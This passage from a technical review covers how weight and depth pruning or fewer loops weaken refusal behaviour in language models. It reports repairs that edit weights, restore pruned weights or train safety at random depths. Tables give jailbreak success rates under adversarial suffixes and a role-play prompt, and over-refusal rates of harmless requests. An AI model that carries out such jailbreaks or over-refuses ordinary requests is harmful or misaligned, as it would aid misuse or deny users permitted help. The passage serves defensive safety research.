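| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, refusals | 0.17 | −41% | 0.13 | −15% |
| | Wanda, Alpaca | 0.17 | −17% | 0.24 | −41% |
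| | Magnitude | 0.60 | −20% | 0.35 | −14% |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, refusals | 0.01 | −18% | 0.04 | 0% |
| | Wanda, Alpaca | 0.04 | −33% | 0.13 | −17% |

Two further attacks, which change how the model picks its tokens, bring the number of results to 20. Attack success fell in 16 of them, stayed the same in three and rose by 2.4% in one.

At best, the edit lowered attack success with adversarial suffixes from 0.24 to about 0.14, or by ten prompts out of 100. The unpruned model's rate was 0.09, so the edit removed about two-thirds of the increase from pruning. Calibrating on refusals had done about as well, at 0.13. The edit helped much less after magnitude pruning, where attack success on plain requests was still about 0.48, three times the unpruned rate. Some of the Llama-3 figures are also doubtful, because a rate of 0.01 is one prompt out of 100 and can't fall by 18%.

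Average accuracy on five language tests changed by at most 0.7 points in any model, and the largest fall on a single test was 2 points. Chhabra and Khalili did not measure whether the edit makes models refuse more harmless prompts. That is its most obvious risk, since the looped models that Azizi and colleagues steered towards refusal also refused more harmless prompts.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) applies the same idea to fine-tuned models by writing the original model's refusal direction into their weights. No one appears to have tried either edit on a model with deleted layers, but both are mathematically possible because the residual stream keeps its width, so $r$ still has the right dimension.

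Depth pruning suits the edit better than weight pruning does in two respects. Weight pruning disturbs every layer, so the direction can shift throughout the model. With depth pruning, if all the deleted layers lie above the layer that $r$ came from, the stream entering that layer is unchanged, and so is $r$. This would hold for Llama-2-7B, because Chhabra and Khalili took its direction from layer 14 and block influence removed layers 21 to 29. Depth pruning also avoids a drawback they mention, which is that the edit fills in some of the zeros that weight pruning created, because removing whole layers creates no such zeros.

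But the edit can only amplify what a layer already writes, and the layers above must still respond to it. If pruning removed the layers that turn this signal into a refusal, a stronger signal may do nothing. A quick check is to add $r$ to the pruned model's residual stream while it runs. If this doesn't produce refusals, editing the weights probably won't either.

### Putting back pruned weights

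The most direct repair is to return some of what pruning took away. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, do this for models that take images as well as text. They suppress each attention head in turn and measure how far the model's output on malicious instructions changes. In the heads that matter most, they then look for pruned weights (which they call neurons) that are important for refusal and were nearly useful enough to keep:

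$$S = \left(S_{\text{safety}}(q) \cap S_{\text{utility}}(p_{\max})\right) \setminus S_{\text{utility}}(p).$$

Here $S_{\text{safety}}(q)$ is the top $q$ per cent of weights when scored on refusals of harmful inputs, and $S_{\text{utility}}(p)$ is the top $p$ per cent when scored on harmless inputs. Pruning kept the weights in $S_{\text{utility}}(p)$, and $p_{\max}$ is a looser limit. The method restores the weights in $S$ to their original values.

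Pruning half the weights of Qwen2.5-VL with Wanda raised its average rate of unsafe responses on two tests from 1.9% to 14.5%, and the repair lowered it to 11.0%. Across six vision-language models, the repair reversed between 15% and 104% of the increase. It also helped two text-only models, which were tested on 100 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's unsafe rate rose from 4% to 23% after pruning and fell to 19% after the repair, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rose from 0% to 6% and fell to 4%. These small reductions required restoring less than 0.002% of the pruned weights in the two models.

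Li, Yi and colleagues found that restoring more weights in Qwen2.5-VL did not help. When they put back entire attention heads, restoring 650 times as many weights, the unsafe rate on one test was 9.4%, compared with 9.0% when they restored fewer. They suggest that some weights make the model less safe.

After depth pruning, the equivalent repair is to reinsert a layer. This is far coarser, because one layer of LLaMA-7B has about 200 million weights, and restoring one of eight deleted layers undoes an eighth of the pruning. A developer could reinsert each deleted layer in turn and keep the one that most improves the refusal gap. Each layer needs testing because Li and Harris found that restoring a skipped layer sometimes made a model less safe.

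It is also possible to reinsert only a layer's MLP. The transplants by Zong and colleagues suggest that this would restore refusal better than reinserting only the attention. But the MLP holds most of the layer's weights, so leaving out the attention would save little.

### Safety training at random depths

Azizi and colleagues changed the safety training so that a looped model would learn to refuse at any number of loops. They trained rank-16 adapters on Ouro-1.4B with 1,200 harmful prompts paired with refusals, 600 general instructions and 600 worked mathematics problems. The mathematics problems kept the model from learning to answer everything in a line or two.

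Standard training computes the loss only after the last of the model's $R$ loops. Random-depth training picks a number of loops $k$ for each example, with every value from 1 to $R$ equally likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{standard}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_R(y\mid x)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{k}\left[-\log p_k(y\mid x)\right],$$

where $p_k(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $y$ after $k$ loops. The two runs used the same data and settings. The safety columns below cover only coherent answers.

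| Safety training | Loops | Refusal rate | Over-refusal | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 4 | 0.887 | 0.150 | 0.737 | 0.079 | 0.783 |
| | 2 | 0.716 | 0.151 | 0.565 | 0.236 | 0.700 |
| | 1 | 0.664 | 0.400 | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.433 |
| Standard | 4 | 0.977 | 0.236 | 0.741 | 0.004 | 0.800 |
| | 2 | 0.988 | 0.449 | 0.539 | 0.012 | 0.617 |
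| | 1 | 0.983 | 0.865 | 0.118 | 0.009 | 0.317 |
| Random depth | 4 | 0.973 | 0.176 | 0.797 | 0.015 | 0.783 |
| | 2 | 0.977 | 0.275 | 0.701 | 0.012 | 0.667 |
| | 1 | 0.984 | 0.585 | 0.399 | 0.008 | 0.300 |

After standard training, the model's harmful compliance rate at one loop was only 0.009, but it also refused 0.865 of harmless requests, and its refusal gap was smaller than before the training. Harmful compliance alone therefore makes the training look more successful than it was. Half of the training examples were refusals, and the adapters act in every loop, so a general tendency to refuse carries over to shallow depths. The ability to refuse harmful prompts selectively carries over less well. In the released Ouro-1.4B, the refusal direction after one loop has a cosine similarity of only 0.412 to its final form, and standard training does not reward forming it earlier.

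Random-depth training raised the gap at one loop to 0.399. When Azizi and colleagues repeated both runs with three random seeds, the gap averaged 0.430 with random depths and 0.066 with standard training, and the two sets of results did not overlap. But the random-depth model still refused more than half of harmless requests at one loop. Adding 700 harmless prompts that sound dangerous lowered this over-refusal by only 3 points, and adding 700 ordinary instructions lowered it by 7. Random-depth training did not reduce accuracy at full depth in the run shown, but at one loop mathematics accuracy fell from 0.433 to 0.300.

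Results on Huginn-0125 were more mixed. Training with random depths kept harmful compliance at or below 0.040 at every depth from 1 to 32 loops, whereas standard training left it at 0.194 at four loops. But at one loop the refusal gap was 0.003, so the model refused harmless prompts about as often as harmful ones. From four loops upwards, standard training gave the larger gap, at 0.453 versus 0.379 at four loops and 0.570 versus 0.532 at 32. On this model, random depths reduced harmful compliance at least partly by making refusals less selective.

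Random-depth training also gave slightly less protection against jailbreaks than standard training. With a prompt to write as a character without morals, Ouro-1.4B's highest harmful compliance at any depth was 0.721 without extra training, 0.155 after standard training and 0.233 after random-depth training.

For an ordinary transformer, the equivalent would be to leave out a different set of layers $S$ for each safety-training example:

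$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dropped}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\left[-\log p_{-S}(y\mid x)\right],$$

where $p_{-S}$ is the model's output without those layers. The sets should resemble cuts that people actually make, such as a run of late layers. This may be harder than training a looped model, because the remaining layers have to take over whatever the missing weights did and keep the text fluent as well as refuse.

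The closest test on an ordinary transformer gives some reason for caution, because the layer-skipping version of Llama-3-8B that Li and Harris trained for safety was still much less safe than the full model. Training with missing layers would be most useful to a developer who releases a chat model for others to prune, since someone who has already chosen which layers to delete can safety-train the pruned model directly.
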